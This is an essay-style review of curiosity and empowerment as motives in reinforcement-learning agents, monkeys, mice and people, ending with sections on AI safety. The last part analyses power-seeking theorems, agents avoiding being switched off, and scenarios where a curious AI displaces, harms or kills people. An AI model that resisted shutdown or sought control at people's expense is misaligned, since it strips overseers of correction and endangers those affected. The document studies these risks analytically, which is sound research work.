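Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, studied what happens as an agent's limitations are removed. In the same environment, a bird that remembered which corridors it had checked, and planned with those beliefs, ate 0.115 worms per step, compared with 0.075 for the limited bird with its best combination of rewards. In another version, the bird could see the worm from anywhere but could plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The exploration reward helped birds with intermediate planning depths, but once a bird could plan eight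 steps ahead, rewarding only eating was optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never benefits from a reward that differs from its designer's goal. This fits the caterpillar, which needed a bonus only when it failed to plan for what it might learn.

### The designer's means and the agent's end

Many engineers would say that the bird's exploration reward is not a goal. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes extrinsic rewards as defining the goal of the problem and intrinsic rewards as signals that help the agent learn. Sorg and colleagues' results support this description. The designer wanted worms, chose the exploration reward only because it led to more of them, and could have left it out if the bird had had a better memory.

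But the bird's own objective ranks exploring above eating. Repeating an action it last took in the same square ten steps ago earns it 0.89, about six times as much as eating a worm. If someone removed all the worms, the bird would still have nearly as much reason to explore. Its reward for exploring doesn't depend on finding food, so by the test of final value, it wants both exploring and eating for their own sake.

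A second experiment by Singh and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Agents lived in a grid with two boxes that contained no food for the first 10,000 steps of their lives. The best reward function the researchers found penalised hungry agents less for opening a box than for being in other states, so the agents spent the first half of their lives opening boxes. When food appeared in the second half, they already knew how to get it, even though opening boxes had never led to food before and they had no information that it would.

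The designer's purpose doesn't settle what the agent wants. Singh and colleagues note that sex and childhood play are both only predictors of evolutionary success, though sex is the more direct one. If curiosity is merely a means, and not a goal, because evolution selected it for its results, then the same is true of hunger.

They also cite evidence that animals don't explore merely because they have learned that exploring leads to food. Hungry rats sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. A signal that an animal has learned to associate with food loses its appeal if food stops following it, but the chance to explore stays appealing even when food never follows.

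However, whether curiosity can be called the agent's end depends on the kind of bonus. It can for the bird's lasting reward and for plain information gain, since both can justify giving up some task reward for useless knowledge. The argument fails for a potential-based bonus, which never justifies that sacrifice, and for a caterpillar that explores only because it may find food. All of these agents might visit the same unfamiliar corridor on their first day. Telling them apart would require making the information useless, letting them learn this, and seeing which still gave something up for it.

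Even then, what the agent values might not match the reward the designer wrote. *Reward Function Design*, a forum post, points out that many agents judge a plan with a learned estimate of its value, not with the reward function. Training tends to bring the estimate close to the reward, but the two can differ in unfamiliar situations. An agent might therefore keep valuing novelty after its designer removes the bonus, or learn to value only the kinds of novelty that led to rewards in training.

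## Human curiosity: paying for useless answers and stopping when satisfied

Neuroscientists have run similar tests on monkeys, mice and people. They offer early news about a reward the subject can't change, and see whether the subject wants the news and what it will give up to get it. An agent that cares only about world states would give up nothing, because the news can't improve any of its choices.

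### Early news about a drink

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, trained two macaques to choose between two coloured targets by looking at one of them. A few seconds later the monkey received either a large drink of water (about 1 millilitre) or a tiny one (0.04 millilitres). The two sizes were equally likely whichever target it chose. Choosing one colour brought up one of two shapes, which showed which drink was coming, while choosing the other brought up one of the same two shapes at random. Within days, one monkey was choosing the informative colour about 80 per cent of the time, and the other monkey was choosing it almost every time.

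Knowing early might have been useful if it let a monkey tense its cheeks before a large drink and enjoy the water more. To reduce this possibility, the experimenters delivered the water directly into the mouth. In a second task, they also added a final cue that always showed the size of the drink 1.5 seconds before it arrived. The monkey then had time to prepare on every trial, and its choice affected only how soon it knew. Both monkeys still chose to know early. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the colours, both monkeys switched their choice, so they were not choosing a colour out of habit.

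The monkeys gave up nothing by making those choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes*, Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin (2015) found that monkeys would also give up water to learn a gamble's result early. According to the University of Rochester, they preferred a gamble whose result they learned immediately, even when it offered up to 25 per cent less water. Hayden compared this to buying a scratch card instead of a ticket for the evening draw, when both pay out at the same time.

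Bussell, Badman and colleagues (2023) extended the test to mice in *Representations of information value in mouse orbitofrontal cortex during information seeking*. A thirsty mouse could poke its nose into either of two ports that were equally likely to give water. Both ports released odours, but only one port's odours showed whether water was coming. Thau (2026) reports in *Wouldn't you like to know?* that the mice chose the informative port 78 per cent of the time. They still preferred it when it gave 4 to 6 microlitres less water than the other port, but not when the shortfall was larger.

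Experimenters can tell human participants that the news is useless. Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024) told 565 people this in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, and had them choose between gambles for small sums of money. Only some gambles revealed their result during the trial. Participants chose these 69 per cent of the time and would give up an average of 1 cent for the news, or 17 per cent of the average expected reward. One monkey in a similar task gave up 16 per cent of its juice. An earlier experiment with 23 people, reported in *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking* (Brydevall, Bennett and colleagues, 2018), also found that participants would pay considerable amounts for early news they couldn't use.

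Only about a third of that 1 cent clearly reflects a wish to reduce uncertainty. Participants gave up 1.06 cents for the news when the outcome was uncertain, but they also gave up 0.72 cents when it was certain and there was nothing to learn. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that some people wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts.

### A habit, a taste for good news, or curiosity

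Someone who pays for news because she wrongly thinks it will help should stop once she learns that it won't. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the human results, because the effect of uncertainty came from participants who correctly reported what the colours meant. The monkeys made more than a hundred choices in a typical session without ever getting more water for choosing the news.

A habit of seeking information, formed outside the laboratory, is harder to rule out. A wild monkey that learns early that a tree is bare can go to another, so information about food is usually useful to it. *A neural network for information seeking* (2019) suggests that an animal that prefers to predict rewards would be better at learning which information lets it control them. But even if the preference arose because it was useful, an animal can still want the information for its own sake, as a hungry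 animal wants food.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka offer a related explanation. Animals learn faster when a cue that predicts a reward can reinforce an action before the reward arrives. This kind of learning works only where informative cues exist, so an animal that depends on it should seek them out. Standard computer models of this learning don't seek out such cues, and one popular version avoids advance information. If this explanation is right, the monkeys' preference for advance information helps them learn in general, although it got them no more water in this task.

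Another possibility is that the monkeys wanted good news and put up with bad news to get it. Suppose the shape for a large drink is worth 3 to a monkey and the shape for a tiny drink is worth −2. The informative target is then worth 0.5 on average, and a meaningless shape is worth 0. The monkey would choose the informative target for the chance to see an exciting shape, so the information would have only instrumental value.

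Bromberg-Martin and colleagues found that people mostly avoided risk and monkeys mostly sought it, yet both groups valued news more when the outcome was less certain. This counts against the idea that the taste for news comes from overweighting good outcomes, which should also make an animal like gambling. The human result is stronger for the group than for individuals. The estimated value of news rose with uncertainty in 60 per cent of participants, but this was statistically significant in only 12 per cent.

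Monkeys also valued news more when it came longer before the drink. Mice, similarly, were more likely to choose information when they had to wait longer for water, according to *Brain Cells Signaling the Value of Knowledge Discovered in Mice*, an account of the mouse study from Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute. It suggests that animals may dislike uncertainty, or that knowing what is coming may make it more pleasant to look forward to. Both explanations predict that information is worth more when the wait is longer. A 2020 brain-imaging study, *The value of what's to come*, supports the second. It found a signal in the human prefrontal cortex that tracked the pleasure of anticipation separately from the expected reward.

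The pleasure of anticipation can't easily explain curiosity about bad news or about events that are already over. *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (Lau, Sakaki and colleagues, 2026) studies people who have made a choice and want to see what the other option would have brought, even though this may make them regret it. In *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry* (2020), people chose to look at images of death, violence or harm.

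Lau and different co-workers published a more direct test in 2020. They showed people magic tricks and then offered them a gamble that could either reveal how the trick worked or give them an electric shock. The more curious people were, the more willing they were to gamble. No later reward depended on the secret, and it was neither good nor bad news about the viewer's future, so this experiment is better evidence for final value than the ones with water and money. An old habit of finding out how things work could still contribute, but by now that habit would be hard to distinguish from a desire for the answer itself.

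### One scale for water and news

*To know or not to know?*, a 2024 review of animal studies, describes the view that information is a "primary reinforcer", meaning it is rewarding in itself, like food. Much of the support for this view comes from brain recordings.

Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka recorded 47 neurons that probably release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from rewards. These neurons fired more when the monkey saw a shape that predicted a large drink. They also fired more when the informative target appeared and less when the uninformative one did, and this difference was greater in the monkey that more strongly preferred the informative target. But the shape presumably mattered to the monkey only because of the drink, so this kind of activity shows that something has value without showing whether the value is final.

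Blanchard and colleagues found separate codes for information and water in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in evaluating options. Hemmelder and Blanchard explain that a neuron there might fire more for water but less for information, or the reverse. Thau reports overlapping but distinct patterns in the same region in mice. These findings may not mean that curiosity is a different kind of drive, because the brain could also encode the size of a drink and the delay before it separately, even though they aren't different kinds of goal.

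To find where the brain combines the value of juice with the value of news, Bromberg-Martin and colleagues recorded 375 neurons in the lateral habenula, a small, evolutionarily ancient structure deep in the brain. Many of these neurons fired less when an offer's total value, counting both juice and news, was higher. When the researchers applied a weak current to the habenula while a monkey looked at the second of two offers, the monkey chose that offer less often, as if it had lost 0.164 millilitres of juice for one animal and 0.036 for the other.

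We would expect a shared scale for water and information if information is one more thing the animal wants, and the effect of the current suggests that this scale helps determine its choices. But any animal that trades water for information needs some way to compare the two, whatever its reasons for wanting the information.

### Making things that make more things

In a 2023 paper, Franziska Brändle and co-workers looked for empowerment in the play of 29,493 people on *Little Alchemy 2*, an online game in which players start with four elements and combine them to make up to 720 objects. Earth and water, for example, make mud. Players favoured combinations that were likely to work, but also objects that would let them make many more objects. The second preference disappeared in a version of the game without recognisable objects, where players could not use what they knew about the world to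 guess which objects would be versatile.

The second version supports the idea that players were estimating what they would be able to do next, as the empowerment robot does with its model of the corridor. It doesn't settle whether they wanted this ability for its own sake, because a player who wants to discover as many objects as possible also has a reason to make versatile ones first. One test would be to tell players that they have only one move left. A versatile object would then have no further use, so if players still preferred to make one, that would be better evidence that they valued the ability for its own sake.

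### Utility over beliefs

Economists had a model of preferences for early news decades before these brain recordings. In ordinary expected utility theory, only the overall probability of each outcome matters, so it makes no difference whether someone learns the result now or later. In 1978 David Kreps and Evan Porteus dropped this assumption. In a simple version of their model with one piece of news, the value of an option is

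V = E[ φ( E[u | news] ) ].

Here u is the utility of the outcome. The inner average is the utility the agent expects after hearing the news, φ is a fixed function, and the outer average is over everything the news might be. If φ is a straight line, the agent doesn't care when the news arrives. If φ is convex, the agent prefers to know early.

Suppose a large drink has a utility of 1, a tiny one has a utility of 0, and φ(x) = x². If the monkey learns the result early, the value is ½ × 1² + ½ × 0² = 0.5. If it doesn't, its expected utility stays at ½ and the value is ½² = 0.25. If the utility of a drink is proportional to its size, the monkey should be willing to give up 29 per cent of the large drink to learn the result early. With an exponent of about 1.7 instead of 2, it should be willing to give up 25 per cent, the largest sacrifice that the University of Rochester reports.

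With φ(x) = x², the value of finding out the result is

E[u²] − (E[u])²,

which is the variance of the utility. Curiosity of this kind differs from information gain because it depends on how much the outcomes differ as well as on how likely they are. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues tested this difference with two kinds of gamble.

| Gamble | Entropy (bits) | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
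| 0 or 1, equally likely | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0, ½ or 1, with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼ | 1.5 | 0.125 | 0.35 |

An agent that values information by the number of bits should value news about the second gamble more. But both people and monkeys valued news about the first more, and the standard deviation predicted their choices better than entropy did. They seem to have cared about the news because it concerned money or juice, not simply because it reduced uncertainty.

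The same formula describes an agent that has to forecast the size of its drink and is penalized by the square of its error. With no news, its best forecast is ½ and its expected penalty is the variance, which full news reduces to zero. So an ordinary forecasting task could again produce the same choices as curiosity, and this one would suit an animal that learns by predicting rewards.

The model supports the view that curiosity is a goal like any other, because u and φ are fixed functions and the agent can trade information against water consistently. It also supports the opposing view in part, because value depends on the monkey's beliefs as well as on what happens in the world. Two trials can end with the same drink at the same time and still differ in value because of what the monkey knew while it waited. The model does not explain why φ is convex, so it is compatible with a dislike of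 uncertainty, pleasure in anticipation or a desire to know.

In 2001 Andrew Caplin and John Leahy proposed a more psychological version, in which people get utility from feelings such as hope and anxiety, which depend on what they expect to happen. This can be a problem for the history claim when those expectations depend on the person's own plans. Suppose one climber plans to attempt a summit on Friday only if the weather is clear, and another plans to go whatever the weather. Friday is clear and both climb. They have done and seen the same things, but the second climber has been more frightened all week because of what she would have done in a storm. As with the robot that tries to spread its visits evenly, the value depends on something the agent planned but never did.

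The history claim still holds if the climber's fear counts as something she observed. This is more reasonable than writing a robot's whole policy into its history, because she actually experiences the fear. But the utility then depends on her feelings as well as on what happened on the mountain.

### Curiosity about one thing

Human curiosity is also usually about a particular question. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) studies this "specific curiosity", which the psychologist George Loewenstein described as "the desire for a particular piece of information". In the paper's example, someone reading a novel comes across a room that looks ordinary except for a splash of dark fluid on the wall. She wants to know how it got there, so she keeps reading. After finishing the book, she doesn't reread it, but she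 goes back to the bookshop for another.

To be curious in this way, she has to be able to think about something she doesn't know. She does this with what the philosopher Ilhan Inan calls an inostensible concept. Hers is "how the dark fluid got on the wall", which she builds out of ideas she already has, such as fluids and walls. The concept refers to the actual story, which she can look for by reading on or by asking a friend who has read the book.

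Ady and colleagues name five properties of specific curiosity:

- *Directedness towards inostensible referents.* The reader looks for the answer to this question, and each new question starts a separate episode of curiosity.
- *Cessation when satisfied.* Her curiosity about the wall stops when she has the answer.
- *Voluntary exposure.* She seeks out situations that will make her curious, such as a visit to the bookshop.
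- *Transience.* Her curiosity is temporary, and it can lapse without an answer if something else takes her attention.
- *Coherent long-term learning.* Over time, her separate questions build on one another and on what she already knows.

They argue that learners with existing forms of machine curiosity would not behave like this reader. To see some of the reasons, suppose our robot hears a thump behind door three. A prediction-error bonus rewards it in the corridor where it heard the surprising noise, so it learns to go back to the corridor, even though what caused the noise is behind the door. The bonus also fades as the noise becomes familiar, even if the robot never finds out what caused it.

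A robot that plans for information gain can do better, because it can work out that opening the door would be informative. But it values all bits equally. If a map of the basement would give it more bits than opening the door, it should choose the map over finding out what caused the thump. A person who wants to know what fell over behind the door would not usually regard the map as a substitute.

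We can aim the robot's curiosity at one question, such as where the tiger is, by rewarding the robot only for becoming less uncertain about the answer. The reward stops when the robot is certain, so curiosity that is aimed at one question and ends when the question is answered could still be reduced to a reward on beliefs.

Transience does cause a difficulty for a reward that depends only on the reader's beliefs about the story. Suppose the phone rings while she is wondering about the wall, and afterwards she no longer cares. The answer has lost its value to her, although her beliefs about the wall haven't changed. The reward must therefore also depend on which question is on her mind. The history claim can still hold, because the phone call is part of her history.

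People voluntarily take on open questions, which shows that they want more than to have none. A detective novel with five equally likely suspects opens a question of 2.32 bits. An agent that loses a point per hour for every unresolved bit should never pick it up. An agent that gains a point for every bit it resolves, with no penalty for opening the question, earns 2.32 points by finishing the book and should then buy another. The reader behaves more like the second agent. She wants to find things out as well as to know them, like the robot that keeps moving the tiger so that it can listen again.

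Ady and colleagues built a simulated agent with some of these properties. It moves around a grid where certain locations make it curious, and each episode of curiosity gives it a target. The agent heads for the target in the short term, but over time it learns to prefer the places that make it curious, not the targets themselves. Three of the five properties were enough to produce this pattern, and the researchers also tested the effect of removing individual properties.

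The designers decided in advance which locations would make the agent curious. Researchers don't agree on what makes people curious. Ady and colleagues cite different theories, which say that curiosity requires conflicting responses to what a person sees, a certain kind of interest, a chance to make sense of something, or a feeling that one will be able to find the answer. The last theory would make curiosity depend partly on a sense of control.

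### A desire to know, or a question

Philosophers disagree about what the reader wants when she is curious. In 2010 Dennis Whitcomb argued that curiosity is a desire for knowledge. On his account, she wants to know how the fluid got on the wall. Ady and colleagues quote his point that this desire requires you "to conceive only of everything your questions are about", so the reader doesn't need to have the answer in mind.

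Jane Friedman argued in 2013 that curiosity and wondering are attitudes towards questions. The content of a belief is a statement, such as "the butler threw the wine", whereas the content of curiosity is a question, such as "how did it get there?" In 2018 Peter Carruthers argued similarly that questioning is a basic attitude, which animals and infants share. It moves them to look for an answer without their having to think about what they know or don't know.

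The two accounts differ on whether curiosity has the first mark of a goal, a target that one can describe without mentioning the agent's own knowledge. If the reader wants *to know* how the fluid got there, describing her target requires mentioning her knowledge, so it fails the test. If the content of her curiosity is just "how did it get there?", it is only about the fluid and the wall. Curiosity would then be directed at the world in much the same way as a desire for a charged battery.

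Even on the second account, curiosity doesn't become a world-state utility. The fluid is already on the wall for some reason, and the reader is trying to change her own state of mind, not that reason. If her friend finishes the book and says nothing, the friend has the answer, but the reader's question is still open. With the battery, what the robot cares about and what it has to change are both separate from what it knows.

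One argument for Whitcomb's view is that a lucky guess doesn't seem to satisfy curiosity. The reader may have guessed correctly on page ten and still want to read on, and a desire for knowledge would explain why. Someone who favours the other view can reply that a guess leaves the question open because the reader isn't yet sure of the answer.

A false answer can end curiosity without fulfilling it. If a prankster tells the reader that the butler did it when it was really the cook, she may believe him and stop wondering. On Whitcomb's account, her desire to know is unfulfilled, because she doesn't know who did it. She would still get the full score for information gain, as the robot did when a prankster's picture fooled it about the coin. A desire to know is therefore closer to the forecaster's objective, which depends on being right. It is a goal about the agent's relation to the world.

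The case for a basic questioning attitude is easier to make with animals. A mouse that pokes its nose into the informative port behaves as though it had the question "water or no water?" Its choice gives no sign that it also thinks "I don't know whether water is coming." Inan, more sceptical, thinks that animals and children without language have only an instinct to seek novelty or sensation. Ady and colleagues consider it hasty to assume that they lack the relevant concepts because they can't communicate them. The experiments with water and juice can't settle this, because a mouse would choose the same port whether it wanted to know or merely had the question.

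## Artificial agents that want knowledge or control: what the classification changes

An AI system with a drive for knowledge or control might affect many people, unlike a monkey that gives up juice to get information early. Some arguments about the safety of such systems depend on what kind of motive the drive is, and the best developed of these is about power.

### A token for three items

Suppose a robot reaches a fork where it can take either a lamp or a token. If it takes the lamp, it keeps it for good. If it takes the token, it can exchange it once for a battery, a wheel or a map, or leave it unspent. While the robot holds the token, its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, if only the three items count as options, and 2 bits if keeping the token counts as a fourth. Once the robot has any of the items, it has nothing left to choose, so its empowerment is 0.

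A robot that earns 1 for each step it has the battery should take the token and spend it immediately. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step of delay would reduce its total reward by a tenth. A robot that maximises empowerment also takes the token, so an observer who saw only the fork could not tell the two robots apart. But the second robot never spends the token, because any purchase would reduce its empowerment from 2 bits to 0.

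Many other goals also make the token worth taking. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a general result of this kind by swapping rewards between states. If we take any reward function that gives its highest number to the lamp and swap that number with the battery's, the robot should take the token instead. Swapping it with the wheel's or the map's has the same effect, so more reward functions favour the token than the lamp.

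Suppose the robot in the token example maximises only its long-run average reward, and the five places it could end up (with the lamp, the battery, the wheel, the map or the unspent token) are equally likely to have the highest reward. Then its best choice is the lamp under one fifth of reward functions, taking and spending the token under three fifths, and taking and keeping the token under one fifth. Turner and colleagues prove that, as in this example, agents that maximise average reward tend to go where they can choose from more final states, but tend not to stay in any particular state, including one with many options.

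Being switched off is like taking the lamp, since both leave the robot in one state forever. Under most reward functions, the robot therefore does best to avoid being switched off if it can. This applies to curious agents too. Turner and colleagues mention that in Atari games, an agent has to avoid dying to satisfy its curiosity, just as it does to win.

Turner and colleagues measure power roughly as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward the agent could get from a state onwards. Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. Suppose the robot already has the token, a nearby machine sells the battery and the wheel, and a distant machine sells all three items. If each item's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of two items is worth 2/3 on average and the best of three is worth 3/4, so the distant machine offers more power. But a slightly impatient robot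 should go there only if the map has the highest reward, which is true for one reward function in three. Turner and colleagues give an example with the same numbers.

Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments where the agent can see the whole state, and they say the results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Counting the reward functions that favor power-seeking also doesn't predict how often it will occur, because designers don't choose rewards at random. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the argument to many ways of making decisions besides optimal ones, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes.

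Whether an agent wants power as a means or for its own sake matters most when someone tries to change its behaviour. If we give the first robot a battery, it has no more use for the token. A battery wouldn't satisfy the empowerment robot, because it values the ability to choose an item more than any item. But an agent can want control for its own sake without wanting more and more of it. A robot with four possible actions can never have more than 2 bits of one-step empowerment, so the robot with the token already has the maximum, though it would still have a reason to stop anyone from taking the token away.

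### Does an ideal agent want control for its own sake?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can be intrinsic even in AIXI, the ideal agent that maximises reward. They work with Self-AIXI, a version that learns partly by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. Let π* be the optimal policy and ζ the agent's prediction of what it will do. With the sum running over the next few steps, they derive

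variational empowerment = −Σ D_KL(π* ‖ ζ) + I(actions; future history).

The first term on the right measures how far the agent's self-predictions are from the optimal policy. As the agent learns, this divergence shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi treat this convergence as equivalent to the agent maximising its variational empowerment, and conclude that an ideal agent seeks control both directly from an inner drive and for the sake of later reward.

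The conclusion doesn't follow from the equation. When the divergence reaches zero, the variational estimate equals the mutual information in the second term, but that information could be large or small. Suppose Self-AIXI earns reward only for having the battery. It learns to predict that it will buy the battery, so the divergence falls to zero. Then it buys the battery, and its empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.

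The second term isn't quite empowerment either, because the derivation uses the optimal policy's actions instead of maximizing over action distributions. If that policy always buys the battery, the purchase carries no information, no matter how many items are on sale.

Hayashi and Takahashi also say that adding the divergence to the agent's objective does not change which policy is optimal. If so, an agent that has finished learning seeks only as much power as it would have sought for reward alone, although the added term could affect it while it learns. They illustrate their claim with an agent that must choose between two regions with the same short-term reward, one of which gives it more control. They write that an empowerment-seeking agent prefers that region because it has more potential for discovering valuable strategies. But that reason is instrumental, and AIXI, which plans for the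 long term, would already take it into account.

An engineer could still build an agent that seeks control for its own sake by making empowerment its reward. The paper gives no good reason to think that every ideal agent is like this. Its warning that even an AI scientist motivated purely by curiosity might seek power is more plausible, but the argument from Turner and colleagues is enough to support it, because a scientist with more energy and instruments can usually learn more.

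### Would a curious AI spare humanity?

Elon Musk is more hopeful about curious AI. When he launched his company xAI in 2023, he proposed to make its AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truthful". Fortune (2023) reports his reason, that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". He thought people were more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes a fuller statement, in which he said that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars".

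Musk also gives understanding the universe as xAI's mission in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to an undated online summary, *xAI's Mission*, he connects curiosity with a need for greater intelligence and longer lives, and gives a special role to carrying humanity into the future. Unlike the argument about interest, this one treats survival as a condition for understanding anything. It shows at most that somebody or something must survive to do the understanding, and a curious AI could meet that condition without humans.

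Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a much worse outcome. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they allow for unlikely exceptions but think the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI is that it uses up the Earth's resources "in pursuit of some end", killing everyone. Their prediction covers many kinds of ends, so we can't apply it to Musk's plan without knowing what a curious AI would rank highest.

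Musk compares a world with humans to one without them, but an AI that could reshape the Earth would have other options. Suppose our robot controls one room. If it leaves the people there alone, it learns 3 bits a day from them. It learns nothing if it evicts them and leaves the room empty, and 4 bits a day if it replaces them with a telescope. For this robot, Musk is right that people are more interesting than an empty room, but it should still replace them with the telescope because it would learn more.

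Learning about something can also destroy it. Suppose the robot can watch a beehive and learn 1 bit a day indefinitely, because the bees keep doing new things, or take the hive apart and learn 20 bits at once. With a discount factor of 0.9, watching is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 bits, so the robot should take the hive apart. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching is worth 100 bits, so it should leave the hive intact. The robot values only information in both cases, and the only difference is how much weight it gives to future information.

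Even if people are the most interesting thing available, the robot may not treat them well. Suppose it learns 3 bits from them on an ordinary day and 5 bits on a day when it sets off the fire alarm. To learn the most, it should set off the alarm. We could give it a separate reward for leaving people in peace, but then their peace would depend on that reward and not on its curiosity.

"Maximally curious" also covers objectives that would produce very different behaviour. An agent that seeks unpredictable observations might keep watching television static. An agent that only wants to know where the tiger is would lose interest in people and everything else once it had seen the tiger. If its score depends only on what it learns about the tiger, it would then have no reason to resist being switched off. An agent that wants to learn everything would have a reason to keep running and to acquire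 more instruments.

These predictions stay the same whether or not we call curiosity a goal. Rewriting information gain as a utility over histories preserves the ranking, so the telescope still ranks above the people. Musk's conclusion would follow if people were the most informative use of the resources they need, for as long as the AI cared about learning, and if treating them well were the best way to learn from them. Whether those conditions hold depends on the world and on the particular reward, so an argument that curiosity is a gentler kind of motive than ordinary goals doesn't support them.

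### Increasing other people's control

If control over the future is useful, an AI could try to increase people's control instead of its own. The usual way to make an AI helpful is to have it infer what a person wants and then help her get it. This can go wrong when she has many possible goals, or when the right one isn't among those the AI considers. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed increasing the person's ability to control her environment, so that she can reach whatever state she wants. They tested the idea with people remotely steering a simulated vehicle or robot with an AI's help.

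Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, asked when this approach would help people get what they want. Their assistant maximises effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. With E for the discounted total of this quantity and J for the person's average reward across many possible goals, they proved that

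√E ≤ (β/e) J,

where β measures how reliably she chooses better actions and e is about 2.718. A high E therefore guarantees a certain level of J. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly, that every state is reachable, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It says nothing about any one goal, so it can't guarantee that the assistant will help a person with the goal she actually has.

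In a simulated cooking game with another program as the player, their assistant scored 91 in a cramped kitchen, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred the player's reward and 69 for one that acted at random.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, tried a related method with real programmers. Programmers write a lot of predictable code, and while they do, their actions carry little information about what the program will become. The assistant should write that code and stop when the programmer has a real choice to make. To find the stopping point, the researchers had a language model estimate how likely each continuation was in code that people had written. They then trained the assistant on the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold.

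Suppose the threshold is one half and the model gives the next four words probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The running product is 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and then 0.22, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, a result that chance alone would produce in about 1.5 per cent of such studies. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The assistant also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. The study is good evidence that programmers like an assistant that stops before an important choice. It's much weaker evidence that a powerful AI should have human empowerment as its main objective, because the method uses the predictability of text as a stand-in for empowerment,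 and the assistant could only suggest code.

### The person next to the user

An assistant that gives one person more control can take control away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and boxes, where an assistant helped a user while a bystander went about its own business. The bystander counted as disempowered if its actions had less influence over its future than they would have had with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table covers 100 layouts.

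| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered by an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered by an assistant that inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's way. Others left it trapped in a corner because freeing it would not help the user. An assistant acting at random might have moved the box by accident, so part of the measured loss comes from the bystander not getting that help.

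The results count against helping one person at a time, whatever the method. The assistant that inferred goals did worse in every row, though the difference was statistically significant only in the last two. Yang and colleagues suggest that it froze the bystander because it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

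An obvious remedy is to add the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user earned less reward. Combining the two people's interests in one objective also requires someone to decide how much each person's control should count.

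Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make that decision explicit. They also object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation as an ability to achieve goals. Their own measure considers each of a person's possible goals g and the discounted probability C_g that she would achieve it if she had that goal. Her power is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ,

where ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2. If she can achieve any of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k.

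Suppose a customer holds the vending-machine token, and we ignore the effect of delay. She could achieve four goals, counting the goal of keeping the token, so she has 2 bits of power. If the machine takes half of all tokens without dispensing anything, the three items contribute a quarter each and her power falls to log₂ 1.75, or 0.81 bits. Now suppose the machine works but she always buys the battery. Her effective empowerment is then 0, but her power by this measure is still 2 bits because she could have bought something else if she had wanted to.

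To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), which gives more weight to people with less power. With ξ set to 1, two people with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1, while one person with 4 bits and another with none have a combined score of −0.09. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they cautiously suggest that an AI might be safer if it softly maximised such a measure than if it maximised a utility directly. "Softly" means it favours better actions without always choosing the best one.

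A further problem is that people often want to use up their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. The assistant should not get in their way. The token example raises the same problem, since the customer's power falls from 2 bits to 0 when she buys the battery she wanted. An assistant that maximized only her power would prefer that she never bought anything. Heitzig and Potham expect their full objective to lead an AI to follow orders and accept correction, which would help if it outweighed the incentive to preserve her options.

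### Formal type and content

Suppose a robot and a customer share the vending machine and there is only one token. A robot that maximises its own empowerment keeps the token, while one that maximises the customer's empowerment gives it to her. A robot that minimises the customer's empowerment makes sure she never gets it. Once the dynamics are fixed, all three objectives are rewards on world states, computed with the same kind of formula. Myers and colleagues warn that someone could turn their helpful assistant into a harmful one by changing a sign. So we can't tell from an objective's formal type whether an agent that has it would be safe to have around.

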